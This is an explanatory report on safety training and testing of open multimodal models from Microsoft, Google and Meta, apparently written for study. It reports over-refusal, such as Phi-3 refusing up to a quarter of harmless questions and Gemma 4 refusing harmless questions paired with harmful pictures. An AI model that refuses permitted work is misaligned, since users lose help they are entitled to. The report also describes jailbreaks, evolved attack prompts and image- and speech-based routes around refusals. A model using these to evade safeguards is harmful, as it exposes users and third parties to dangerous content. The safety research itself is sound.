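The Phi-3 models refused far more harmful questions than the older Phi-2, but they also refused between an eighth and a quarter of the harmless ones. Haider and colleagues describe this as a trade-off across all the models they tested. Llama 3 refused more harmful questions than two of the three Phi-3 models and far fewer harmless questions than any of them, which suggests that the trade-off need not be so steep.

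The first Phi-3 tests were in English only. Fluent speakers later tested the largest of the multilingual Phi-3.5 models, released in August 2024, by hand in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. It behaved similarly in all four languages and usually refused direct requests for harmful content, though often in English when the request was in another language. Longer conversations could still draw out harmful content in every language tested.

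Microsoft also had to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Haider and colleagues argue that releasing Phi-3 added little risk because larger models and other sources of information were already available. This argument is plausible for a 3.8-billion-parameter model, but it depends on what other developers have already released. If every developer relied on it, it would justify very little safety training.

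### Phi-3.5-Vision with and without safety training

The break-fix paper covers only text models. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes Phi-3.5-Vision, which connects an image encoder to the text model Phi-3.5-mini. Microsoft included safety examples in both the supervised and preference stages of training. Some were text-only, and others were image examples that Microsoft made itself. Its internal red team also tested the model.

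Microsoft also scored a version of the model without the safety post-training. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher is safer. RTVLM is a public red-teaming test for vision-language models.

| Test | Without safety training | With safety training | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen-VL-Chat | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's internal test | 7.06 | 8.16 | 5.44 | 7.27 | 8.55 |
| RTVLM | 3.56 | 5.44 | 3.86 | 4.78 | 6.81 |
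| VLGuard | 4.66 | 9.10 | 5.62 | 8.33 | 8.90 |

Microsoft made the same kind of comparison that outside researchers made for LLaVA, but for the model it released itself. Without safety training, Phi-3.5-Vision scored below LLaVA-1.6 on both public tests. Its language model had presumably already learned to refuse harmful text, so the low scores fit the earlier finding that such refusals carry over poorly to images.

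The size of the gain is harder to judge. Microsoft chose the categories for its image examples from public and internal safety benchmarks, so the training may have fitted these tests unusually well. That could help explain why the VLGuard score nearly doubled while the RTVLM score rose by less than two points and stayed well below GPT-4V's. The scores are also averages and can't be converted into attack success rates, and the report gives no over-refusal figures for images.

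The model still sometimes solved captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and described scam images that contained disinformation. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* attributes these failures partly to skills the model learned in capability post-training, such as reading text in images. A request to read a captcha looks much like a request to read a receipt, and ordinary training rewards the model for answering both.

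### Phi-4-Multimodal: text, images and speech

Phi-4-Multimodal (2025) has 5.6 billion parameters and accepts text, images and speech. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes separate safety work for each kind of input.

| Input | Safety training data | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Public and in-house datasets, machine-translated into other languages, plus examples based on red-team findings | Harmful answers to 4% of test prompts, against 4.25% for GPT-4o-mini |
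| Speech | The text safety data, read aloud by a synthetic voice | Harmful answers to 3.25% of test prompts, against 1% for GPT-4o |
| Images with text | Safety examples of unstated origin and number, within the general training data | 7.96 out of 10 on the internal test, 6.39 on RTVLM and 8.91 on VLGuard |

For text and speech, Microsoft calls the share of harmful answers the "defect rate". GPT-4o wrote the adversarial text prompts and judged the answers for violence, sexual content, self-harm and hate. The rate was 2.25% on text prompts that included known jailbreaks, lower than on prompts without them. The report suggests the model recognises these attempts and becomes more cautious. Known jailbreaks are the easiest to train against, so the figure is a poor guide to how the model would handle new ones.

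Microsoft designed Phi-4-Multimodal so that adding images and speech would not damage its text abilities. It froze the language model, Phi-4-Mini, and trained separate sets of added weights for images and speech. A text-only request should therefore pass through the unchanged Phi-4-Mini. LLaVA's training changed the language model itself, which is probably why that model lost some of its refusal behavior.

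Phi-4-Multimodal's safety results are close to those of Phi-4-Mini. It refused 92% of harmful XSTest questions, against 93.5% for Phi-4-Mini, and 26.4% of harmless ones, against 20.8%. Its average defect rate across eight languages was 5.06%, against 3.91%, and the rate was higher in every language, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The report notes the extra caution on harmless questions but doesn't explain why a frozen language model would behave differently. The changes are much smaller than those in LLaVA-1.5.

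Microsoft acknowledges two limits of the speech training. The data contained only voices, and Microsoft did not train the model against attacks designed specifically for audio. A synthetic voice reading written requests may also miss important features of real speech, such as tone or hesitation.

Speech carries a risk that written text mostly avoids, because a voice can suggest someone's age, origin or health. Microsoft therefore asked Phi-4-Multimodal to guess 12 sensitive attributes, including race, religion and medical conditions, from recordings whose words gave no relevant information. The model guessed on 27% of the prompts, compared with 49% for Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba. Adding a system prompt, a standing instruction that the deployer puts before the conversation, lowered Phi-4-Multimodal's rate to 0.4%. But anyone who runs the downloaded model can leave that instruction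 out, so 27% is the better measure of what the training achieved.

On the image tests, Phi-4-Multimodal scored nearly a point higher than Phi-3.5-Vision on RTVLM and about 0.2 points lower on each of the other two. This time, Microsoft did not publish scores for a version without safety training. The report also gives no safety results for spoken questions about images, although the model accepts them.

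### The 2026 vision model

Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, released in March 2026, appears to be the newest Phi model that accepts images. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning-vision and the lessons of training a multimodal reasoning model* describes it as a compact model that is good at mathematics, science and finding buttons and menus on a screen.

Safety post-training continued, but Microsoft published less about it. Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, describe three training stages. The safety data enters in the last stage, together with long documents and tasks that involve several images. This stage used 12 billion tokens (words or pieces of data of similar size), about 6% of the total, and safety accounts for an unstated part of that. The safety data consisted of examples generated inside Microsoft and four public datasets:

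- Hateful Memes, for recognising hateful content in pictures with captions
- VLGuard, which Microsoft had used as a test for earlier Phi models
- Think-in-Safety, which contains written reasoning about safety
- WildGuard, which covers harmful text requests and refusals

Microsoft then ran automated red-teaming. The defect rate was 1.4% for text and 4.5% for images with text. The higher rate for images may reflect weaker safety training, harder prompts or both. Aneja and colleagues don't give the number of prompts or describe them in detail.

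Microsoft also doesn't describe repeated rounds of training and red-teaming, or tests by a human red team. It may have done both without reporting them, since the safety section is barely a page long. The report includes no comparison with a version without the safety training, and no over-refusal rate. That rate matters because Microsoft's safety data included VLGuard and Think-in-Safety, and in Rong and colleagues' experiments, training on either dataset alone sharply increased over-refusal. Microsoft mixed its safety data with a large amount of ordinary data, which probably limited the problem, but it published no figures that could confirm this.

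The safety training may also have covered fewer languages. Microsoft had translated the safety data for Phi-4-Mini into several languages, but Aneja and colleagues do not mention doing this. In the 2026 model card, Microsoft warns that the model was trained mainly on English and may perform worse in other languages.

### Testing the same request in 24 forms

Microsoft made separate safety data for speech and images, which would be unnecessary if refusals learned from text carried over completely. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far refusals carry over by comparing a model's responses to the same harmful request in different forms. The benchmark has 972 requests, each in 24 forms that use text, images, video and audio alone or in combination, for a total of 23,328 test items.

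A model can appear safe simply because it did not understand a noisy recording or a strange picture. Pan and colleagues therefore first asked each model a harmless question about what it saw or heard. They then calculated the attack success rate only for inputs it had understood:

$$a = \frac{\text{understood requests that the model answered harmfully}}{\text{all requests that the model understood}}$$

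Suppose a model receives 100 harmful recordings, understands 40 of them and gives harmful answers to 20 of those 40. Its ordinary attack success rate is 20%, but its conditional rate, which counts only the recordings it understood, is 50%. The conditional rate better indicates what could happen once the model understands more recordings.

They tested seven open models, though not Phi-4-Multimodal, and four of Google's closed Gemini models. Most became less safe as the inputs grew more complex. For VITA-1.5, an open model, the conditional rate was 5.1% with one kind of input but about 37% with two or three. For MiniCPM-o 2.6, an open model for text, images and sound, it rose from 17.6% with one kind to 47.3% with two and 60.2% with three. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni had the best overall safety of the open models, with rates of 11.2%, 21.5% and 24.2% for one, two and three kinds of input. Several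 of the researchers work at Alibaba, but the test data is public, so others can check the result.

Five AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and people reviewed the close votes. One of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the models tested. In a sample of 500 answers, the vote on whether an answer was harmful matched the human judgment 89.6% of the time. The test is therefore accurate enough to detect large differences between models but not to rank models with similar scores.

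### Whether safety training carries over

Pan and colleagues then trained MiniCPM-o 2.6 on four existing safety datasets, one at a time. HH-Harmless, from Anthropic, and PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, contain only text. VLGuard and SPA-VL also contain images, but none of the four contains audio. The team used supervised fine-tuning for VLGuard and DPO for the rest. The table gives conditional attack success rates and, in the last column, accuracy on OmniBench, a test of general ability.

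| Training of MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% | 44.8% |
| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% | 44.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.8% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% | 43.7% |
| VLGuard (image and text) | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% | 43.7% |
| SPA-VL (image and text) | 5.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 20.1% | 42.6% |

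To compare gains across inputs with different starting points, the researchers combined the attack success rate $a$ with the share of understood requests that the model refused, $r$:

$$S = \frac{(1-a)(1+0.5\,r)}{1.5}$$

A score of 1 means the model refused everything harmful. For requests with an image, speech and text, the original model scored 0.28 ($a = 0.613$, $r = 0.180$). After training on VLGuard, it scored 0.65 ($a = 0.252$, $r = 0.600$). The training closed $(0.65 - 0.28)/(1 - 0.28)$, or about 51%, of the gap to a perfect score.

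Each dataset closed the gap most on the kind of input it contained, which Pan and colleagues call a "diagonal effect". HH-Harmless closed 48% of the gap on text but only 25% on images with text. VLGuard closed 69% on images with text, 57% on speech with text and 51% on all three together. Attack success rates followed the same pattern, with HH-Harmless lowering the rate by 63% on text and by about 35% on images with text.

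Pan and colleagues emphasise that, even after training on images and text, the model gave harmful answers to more than 20% of the requests that combined an image, speech and text. These requests were not designed to defeat safeguards, so a determined attacker would probably get harmful answers more often.

But safety training on images also carried over to speech. Training on either VLGuard or SPA-VL, which contain no audio, cut the attack success rate on speech by about two-thirds, more than training on either text-only dataset did. Training on images may teach a model to refuse harmful content in more than one form, although Pan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

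Text-only training also helped more with images than it had in earlier experiments. In the VLGuard study, text-only safety data barely lowered LLaVA's attack success rate on FigStep's pictures of text. Here, HH-Harmless cut the rate on similar pictures by more than 20 percentage points. The training method probably doesn't explain the difference, since Lee, Kim and colleagues used text-only preference training and saw only a small improvement on images. The models differ in many ways, so the amount of transfer may depend on how each model learned to connect images with words, and developers can't assume that a result from another model will hold for their own.

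General ability fell by at most 2.3 percentage points. The safety benchmark contains only harmful requests, so it can't measure over-refusal, which was the main drawback of VLGuard in other studies. Pan and colleagues also tried three methods that adjust a model's answers during use without retraining it. With these methods, attacks combining an image, speech and text still succeeded between 34% and 53% of the time, clearly more often than after training on VLGuard or SPA-VL.

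### Converting the safety data

One remedy is to convert existing safety data into the missing forms, as Microsoft did when it turned written requests into speech. Pan and colleagues tested this by converting two datasets, HH-Harmless and VLGuard, into four forms each: text, image with text, speech with text, and all three together. They then trained a separate copy of MiniCPM-o 2.6 on each of the eight resulting datasets.

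Training on the matching form worked slightly better than training on the original dataset. But the improvement was smallest for requests that combined an image, speech and text, even when the training data had that form. Pan and colleagues conclude that these requests are inherently harder, because the model has to work out what several inputs mean together. They kept the amount of data the same, so more examples might close the gap. They also trained each copy on only one form, whereas a developer would normally mix them.

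This suggests that converting Phi-4-Multimodal's text safety data into speech was a reasonable step, but probably not enough for spoken questions about images. Microsoft would need to test that combination directly, because a model that does well on speech and images separately may still be unsafe when it receives both.

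## Google Gemma 3 and 4: safety policies with few published figures

Google describes safety training for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, but publishes far fewer results than Microsoft did for Phi. Gemma 3 came out in March 2025 in four sizes, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, and all but the smallest accept images. All five Gemma 4 models, from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters, accept images. AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), an assessment of Google's public summary of the models, dates Gemma 4's release to 2 April 2026. The technical report followed in July.

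### The two reports compared

The table compares the safety section of the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) with what Google DeepMind wrote about Gemma 4.

| | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content | Child sexual abuse; hate speech and harassment; dangerous content; sexually explicit content; harmful disclosure of personal information; medical advice against the scientific consensus | Child sexual abuse; hate speech; harassment; dangerous content; sexually explicit content |
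| Safety training | Filtered pre-training data, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from human feedback | Filtered data and "train-time mitigations" |
| Tests for violations | Synthetic adversarial queries, with answers labelled by human raters | Automated and human evaluations, without safety filters |
| Result | Violation rate "significantly low overall" | "Minimal" violations for text and images |
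| Over-refusal | No result | "Unjustified refusals" low, no rate |
| Knowledge relevant to mass-casualty weapons | Low, on question-based tests | No result |

Gemma 4's list omits personal information and medical advice, but it is only one item shorter because it counts hate speech and harassment separately. Both omitted subjects matter for a model that can interpret a photograph of an identity card or a rash. Google may still train Gemma 4 on them, but outsiders can't tell whether an answer on either subject would break its policy.

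According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Gemma 3 first learned to imitate a larger model's answers. Reinforcement learning then rewarded helpfulness, mathematics, coding and other skills while discouraging harmful answers. The report gives no details of the safety data, and Google doesn't say how many safety examples it used, how many included images, or how the model behaved without them. Google DeepMind describes Gemma 4's post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, so its "train-time mitigations" probably include the same methods.

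Only the instruction-tuned versions receive this training. Google also releases the pre-trained versions, whose only built-in protection is that their training data was filtered. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, lists about 800,000 downloads of the pre-trained version in a month. Many of these users probably want to do their own post-training, and any refusals would then depend on how they train the model.

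The model card for Gemma 3 has more detail about testing than the one for Gemma 4. Google had several teams red-team Gemma 3. Staff outside the development team ran further tests, didn't show the developers the prompts, and reported to an internal council that reviews releases. Google acknowledged that all the prompts were in English. The Gemma 4 card leaves out these details, although Google advertises support for more than 140 languages. According to the card, Gemma 4 undergoes the same safety evaluations as Google's closed Gemini models. Those evaluations may be more thorough, but Google doesn't publish the results for Gemma.

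Google also claims "minimal policy violations" in both model cards, in nearly identical sentences, yet it says that Gemma 4 is significantly safer than Gemma 3. "Minimal" must therefore describe two quite different violation rates, which readers don't know.

The sentence about Gemma 4 covers text and image inputs at all sizes. Three of the five sizes also accept audio, and Google publishes their scores for transcribing and translating speech but no safety results for spoken requests. Microsoft published a safety figure for spoken requests to Phi-4-Multimodal. Pan and colleagues found that refusals learned from text only partly carry over to speech.

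Google published no weapons result for Gemma 4, which is a larger gap. It tested Gemma 3's knowledge of biological, radiological, nuclear and chemical hazards because the model had improved at science and mathematics. Gemma 4 improved much more, and its largest model scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 42.4% for the largest Gemma 3 model. Google's reason for testing Gemma 3 therefore applies more strongly to Gemma 4. Google may have tested Gemma 4 without publishing the result.

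### ShieldGemma 2, a separate image filter

Google also offers a guard model for images. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a classifier that Google made by fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The classifier takes an image and a written policy, and answers whether the image breaks the policy. Google trained it on three policies, which cover sexually explicit images, dangerous content, and violence and gore. Deployers can write other policies, but Google did not train it on those.

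The training data included about 10,000 computer-generated images for each policy and 120,000 images from the web. A Gemini model labelled them, so ShieldGemma 2 largely learned Gemini's judgments. Its score comes from the log-probabilities $\ell$ that it gives to the words "Yes" (a violation) and "No":

$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{Yes}}/T} + \alpha}{e^{\ell_{\text{Yes}}/T} + e^{\ell_{\text{No}}/T} + 2\alpha}$$

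The constants $T$ and $\alpha$ adjust how confident the scores are. With $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, probabilities of 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give a score of $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. A deployer would block an image with this score at a threshold of 0.5 but allow it at 0.8.

On Google's own test, ShieldGemma 2 caught 90.4% of the violent images, and 80.3% of the images it flagged for violence were real violations. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 85.0%, compared with 80.1% for the ordinary Gemma 3. It scored lower on UnsafeBench, a public set of images that Google relabelled to match its policies. Its F1 score for sexual content was 64.2% on UnsafeBench, compared with 88.6% on Google's test.

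Google's *Safer and Multimodal*, a blog post for developers, recommends ShieldGemma 2 as an input filter for any vision-language model. But the classifier checks only a single image, not the user's question. It would presumably pass the photograph of cleaning products whether the user asked how to store them or how to poison a neighbour. Google also says the classifier is not designed for harm that arises from text inside a picture. ShieldGemma 2 can therefore screen out some harmful pictures, but Gemma itself would still have to refuse most of the requests in earlier sections.

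### Independent tests with images

Outside researchers have published some of the figures that Google left out. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a competing family of open models, includes results on MM-SafetyBench, where lower scores are safer. Gemma 4 12B scored 18.0%, better than Qwen3-VL-8B (22.0%), Molmo2-8B (25.1%) and EuroVLM-9B (52.1%). If the score is the share of harmful answers, as is usual for this test, nearly one in five of Gemma's answers was harmful, too many to easily describe as minimal, as Google does. Google may have used easier prompts or a narrower definition of a violation.

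Two other groups measured how adding a picture changes refusals. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, with and without a plain white image. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 472 harmful requests, and also paired harmful pictures with unrelated harmless questions. The two groups used different requests, so the table does not compare Gemma 3 with Gemma 4.

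| Model | Input | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Text only | 76.9% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Text and blank image | 92.5% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Text only | 94.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Text and harmful image | 99.5% | 17.4% |

Both Gemma models refused more often when a request included a picture. By contrast, in the blank-image test, a version of LLaVA-1.5 without safety training saw its refusal rate for harmful requests fall from 61.8% to 29.3%. This is fairly good evidence that Gemma's refusals extend to requests with pictures, although it doesn't show which part of Google's training is responsible. For Gemma 3, a long passage of neutral text increased refusals even more than the blank image did, so the effect may not be specific to images.

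The drawback is that Gemma 4 refused 17.4% of harmless questions when they came with an unrelated harmful picture, and 32.1% when the picture contained harmful text. Google's claim that unjustified refusals are low holds for the text-only questions in this test, but not for the questions paired with these pictures.

Neither test required a model to work out whether a picture and a request are dangerous together. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 60 pairs of images. Each pair accompanies a single request, and its two images differ only in one small detail, such as whether a traffic light is red when the user asks about crossing. Gemma 3 12B judged 15 of the 60 unsafe images to be safe and 22 of the 60 safe ones to be unsafe. In 12 of the 15 missed cases, it correctly answered a direct question about the dangerous detail,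 so it had seen the hazard but did not use it in its judgment. These were yes-or-no judgments, and a model might still include a warning in an ordinary answer.

There is less evidence about audio. *MCBench* (2026), a safety test for models that combine several kinds of input, lists Gemma 4 12B among the models that tended to overlook unsafe situations involving social harm. It also tests judgments about safety, so it doesn't provide what is missing from Google's results on spoken requests.

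The best check on Google's claims of progress between generations is a text-only study, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026). It used a program that repeatedly altered jailbreak prompts and kept the most successful ones.

| Model | Attack success rate, evolved prompts | Attack success rate, plain harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.7% | 11.3% |
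| Gemma 4 31B | 12.3% | 4.6% |

The results support Google's claim that Gemma 4 is safer than Gemma 3, but conflict with the Gemma 3 model card, which reports major safety improvements over earlier Gemma models. Mitra suggests that adding vision may have disrupted Gemma 3's refusals of harmful text prompts, as happened with LLaVA. Gemma 4 also accepts images, so any such damage is avoidable. Other changes in training could explain the result equally well. The evidence is limited to three runs per model. A small language model graded the answers, and in a sample, a larger model confirmed only 74% of those the small model had labelled harmful.

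### Relying on tests of a stronger model

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives two reasons for limiting scrutiny of the release. One is a rule of thumb that thorough tests of a more capable model often provide enough assurance about less capable ones. Google therefore ran "a streamlined set of evaluations" on Gemma 3 and reserved in-depth tests of dangerous capabilities for models that might pose a higher risk.

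This is reasonable for capabilities. If a strong model can't help someone design a biological weapon, a weaker model with similar training probably can't either. But this holds only if the stronger model is safe because it lacks the ability. If it has the ability and Google controls its use with account bans and filters, the test doesn't show that a model with downloadable weights is safe. The weaker model must also have no special strength in the dangerous subject. Google doesn't name the stronger model or give its results, so readers can't check either condition.

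The argument fails for refusals, which depend on each model's safety training. On MM-SafetyBench, the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 scored 28.5% and the 8-billion-parameter version 38.0%, so testing only the larger model would have made the smaller one look safer than it was. Tests of Gemma 4 31B would likewise have given false assurance about the less capable Gemma 3 12B. Google did not apply the argument to refusals, since it tested Gemma 3 itself for policy violations.

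### Pointing to other open models

Google's other reason is that Gemma 3 would have a "negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" because larger, powerful open models were already available. Microsoft had made a similar argument about Phi-3, and Thinking Machines Lab later made one about Inkling.

The ranking in Google's own report only partly supports this. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, Gemma 3 27B scored 1338. DeepSeek-R1 was the only open model listed above it, with 1363. DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were much larger but scored lower. Google also notes in the report that the rival open models it names could not process images, but its argument omits other open vision-language models, such as Qwen2-VL.

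A model that is no more capable than its rivals can still increase risk if many more people can run it privately. Google's compressed version of Gemma 3 27B takes up about 14 gigabytes and can run on a good home computer, while DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, would need more than 300 gigabytes at the same precision.

Google did not repeat the argument for Gemma 4, although it would have been stronger for that model. In June 2026, at least six open models ranked above Gemma 4 31B, and all of them had more than 700 billion parameters.

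If every developer used this argument, the combined effect could be large even when each release adds little. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that is 5% more useful to an attacker than the best open model before it. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small and cite the previous release as part of its justification, but the last model is $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$ times as useful to an attacker as the one they started from.

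The comparison with other models is also mainly about attackers, who can choose any model. Someone in distress who asks an app built on Gemma about self-harm gets Gemma's answer, and a harmful answer is no less dangerous because DeepSeek-R1 exists. So even where the comparison justifies releasing a model, it is not a reason to give that model less safety training.

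## Meta: from Llama 3.2 Vision to Muse Spark Open

Meta has changed its approach to safety training over three generations of open multimodal models. For Llama 3.2 Vision (September 2024), it added image layers to a language model that already refused harmful requests, without changing that model's weights. It trained Llama 4 (April 2025) on text and images together, so there was no finished text model to preserve. Muse Spark Open (October 2026) began as a model that Meta ran on its own servers. Meta gave it more safety post-training before publishing the weights.

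### Freezing the language model

Llama 3.2 Vision has two sizes, 11 billion and 90 billion parameters. Inside them are the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 text models, and the rest is an image encoder and a set of added layers called an adapter. Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. LLaVA puts image vectors into the same sequence as the words. Meta instead inserted a new layer after every fourth layer of the language model, and the word vectors draw information from the picture there. In simplified form, each new layer calculates

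$$h' = h + \tanh(g)\,\mathrm{CrossAttn}(h, Z)$$

Here $h$ is a word's vector at that depth, $Z$ is the set of image vectors, and $g$ is a learned number that controls how much the picture changes $h$. $\mathrm{CrossAttn}$ picks out the parts of the picture relevant to the word. If the user sends no picture, the model skips the new layers, so $h' = h$ and the rest of the calculation is the same as in Llama 3.1.

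Meta trained the encoder and the adapter but, according to its release post, "intentionally did not update the language-model parameters". It wanted to keep the text abilities intact so that developers could replace Llama 3.1 with the new model. Freezing these parameters also preserves refusals, whereas LLaVA-1.5 probably lost some of Vicuna's refusals because its vision training changed Vicuna's weights. A text-only request to Llama 3.2 Vision should get the same answer that Llama 3.1 would have given, even if that answer is harmful. Developers should still check this, because Phi-4-Multimodal's refusal rate on text requests shifted by a few points even though Microsoft also froze its language model.

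Freezing the language weights gives much less protection once the input includes a picture. The image changes the vectors passing through those weights, and Llama 3.1's safety training never included vectors altered in this way. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses when an internal signal of harm exceeds 1, and the words of a harmful request raise that signal to 1.4. If a photograph lowers the signal by 0.6, to 0.8, the model answers. A picture can also make refusal more likely, as it did for Gemma 3, so only tests with images can show the effect on a particular model.

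### Safety data for text and for pictures

The refusals that Llama 3.2 Vision inherited came from a fairly well documented process. Grattafiori and colleagues tracked a violation rate, which is close to an attack success rate, and a false refusal rate for harmless requests. They mixed safety examples into the ordinary fine-tuning data and added "borderline" prompts, which look harmful but are not. They included both adversarial and borderline prompts in the DPO preference data, and found that pairs of very different answers worked best. Some of the adversarial prompts came from Rainbow Teaming, an automated search for attacks that differ in topic and style.

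The 8-billion-parameter text model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to become about as safe, and was harder to train without causing needless refusals. Grattafiori and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at telling borderline requests from hostile ones. The 11-billion-parameter vision model, which more people can run at home, was built on the 8-billion-parameter text model.

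For images, the *Llama 3* paper mostly describes filtering. Meta scanned the training images for child sexual abuse material, removed image-text pairs with sexual or violent content, and blurred every face. Blurring makes it harder for a model to learn who people are. The model card for Llama 3.2 Vision also mentions further tests and mitigations to stop the model from identifying individuals.

Meta then post-trained the model over several rounds, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers and a reward model picks the best for further training. Meta included safety data but did not say how much, or how many of the examples had pictures. Because the language model stayed frozen, safety examples with images could change only the encoder and the adapter. They could probably train these parts to trigger refusals that Llama 3.1 had already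 been trained to give, but it would be harder to teach a new kind of judgment this way, such as giving conditional advice about wild mushrooms.

Meta's red team attacked the model repeatedly, and Meta used the findings in later tests and training data. The model card doesn't give a violation rate or a false refusal rate for requests with images, so readers can't tell how well the refusals carried over to them. To assess whether the model could help with cyberattacks, Meta relied on its tests of the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, because it judged that vision adds little to that risk. Google similarly relied on a stronger model for Gemma 3, but Meta named the model it had tested, so readers can look up the results. For chemical, biological and similar weapons, Meta ran extra tests and concluded that image understanding was unlikely to have increased the model's scientific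 capabilities.

### Llama 4: text and images together

Llama 4 came in two sizes, Scout with 109 billion parameters and Maverick with 400 billion, and each uses 17 billion for any given word. Meta trained both on text, images and video from the start. It used a frozen Llama model at one point to fit the image encoder to the language model, not to preserve refusals. The new models had no earlier refusals to lose, so post-training had to teach them to refuse in response to both text and images.

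That post-training consisted of a short round of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then a short round of DPO. According to Meta's model card for Llama 4, contractors and AI each wrote part of the safety data, which again included borderline and hostile prompts. Meta said it emphasized reducing refusals of harmless requests and removing "preachy" language. In the release post, it reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% for Llama 3.3 to below 2% for Llama 4.

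Refusing less often is a real improvement for users, but the model card doesn't give a violation rate for text or images. Readers therefore can't tell whether Llama 4 became better at recognising harmless requests or simply answers more of everything. Meta also suggested a system prompt for developers who want even fewer refusals. It includes an instruction that the model need not be respectful if the user asks it to say something rude.

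Meta described one addition to its red-teaming, Generative Offensive Agent Testing (GOAT). It uses an AI attacker that holds a whole conversation with the model and changes tactics as it goes, as a moderately skilled person would. This frees human testers to look for newer kinds of attack. Meta tested Llama 4 on up to five images at a time and makes developers responsible for testing it with more.

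### Llama Guard and the advice to add safeguards

Meta warns in the model cards for both generations that its models are "not designed to be deployed in isolation" and tells deployers to add safeguards, in particular its own guard model, Llama Guard. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version that accepts images, which Meta made by fine-tuning the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision. This version classifies an image and the user's request, optionally with the model's answer, as "safe" or "unsafe". For unsafe content, it also lists one or more of 13 categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons, hate, self-harm, privacy and elections.

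Llama Guard checks the picture and the request together, while Google's ShieldGemma 2 checks only the picture. Meta advises against using Llama Guard on pictures alone. The first version handles only one image at a time and works best in English.

Meta released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025 with Llama 4's other safety tools. Meta made the 12-billion-parameter model by pruning Llama 4 Scout. It accepts several images and adds a fourteenth category, the abuse of tools that run code. Meta tested both versions on its own data but used different tests for each.

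| Guard model and test | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, requests | 62.3% | 5.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, answers | 91.6% | 1.6% | 93.8% |
| Llama Guard 4, one image | 41% | 9% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 4, several images | 61% | 9% | 52% |

Although the newer model's figures look much worse, Meta reports that it caught 10 percentage points more of the harmful cases than Llama Guard 3 Vision did on the same one-image test, so the older model must have caught only about 31% of them. The second set of tests was evidently far harder or used a different definition of harm. A deployer who saw only the 2024 figures would have expected the filter to catch nearly all harmful cases.

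Checking the answer as well as the request should help. In the 2024 figures, the first check misses 37.7% of harmful requests and the second misses 8.4% of harmful answers. If these errors were independent, about 3% of harmful exchanges would get past both checks ($0.377 \times 0.084 \approx 0.03$). That is unlikely, because the same network makes both decisions, and an image that causes an error in one check may well cause one in the other.

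### The limits in the European Union

The multimodal Llama models were also less open in Europe than elsewhere. The acceptable use policy for Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) withholds the licence for multimodal models from people who live in the European Union and companies based mainly there. European users may still use products that others have built on the models. The text-only Llama 3.2 models had no such limit. Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4, where it covered both main models because they accept images.

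Meta had announced the policy in July 2024, two months before Llama 3.2 came out. It told the news site Axios that it would hold back its multimodal models in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". According to Axios, the difficulty was data protection law, particularly whether Meta could train on European users' posts, rather than the EU's new AI Act. In June, regulators had asked Meta to pause that training. Meta still planned to release the models in the United Kingdom, which has nearly the same data protection law, because it considered the regulators there more predictable.

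None of these reasons concerns how the models respond to harmful requests. The exclusion could make safety work harder. Its wording covers every multimodal model in the Llama 3.2 collection, which appears to include Llama Guard 3 Vision, so a European company could not use Meta's image guard with another model. A European university also could not get a licence to study how well Llama 3.2 Vision refuses harmful requests.

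Meta's next open multimodal model did not have this limit. Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, came out in August 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no regional exclusions. Amanda Brock, head of the industry group OpenUK, called this "markedly different from Llama" and added that Meta had released only the weights, not the training data or code (Saini, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026).

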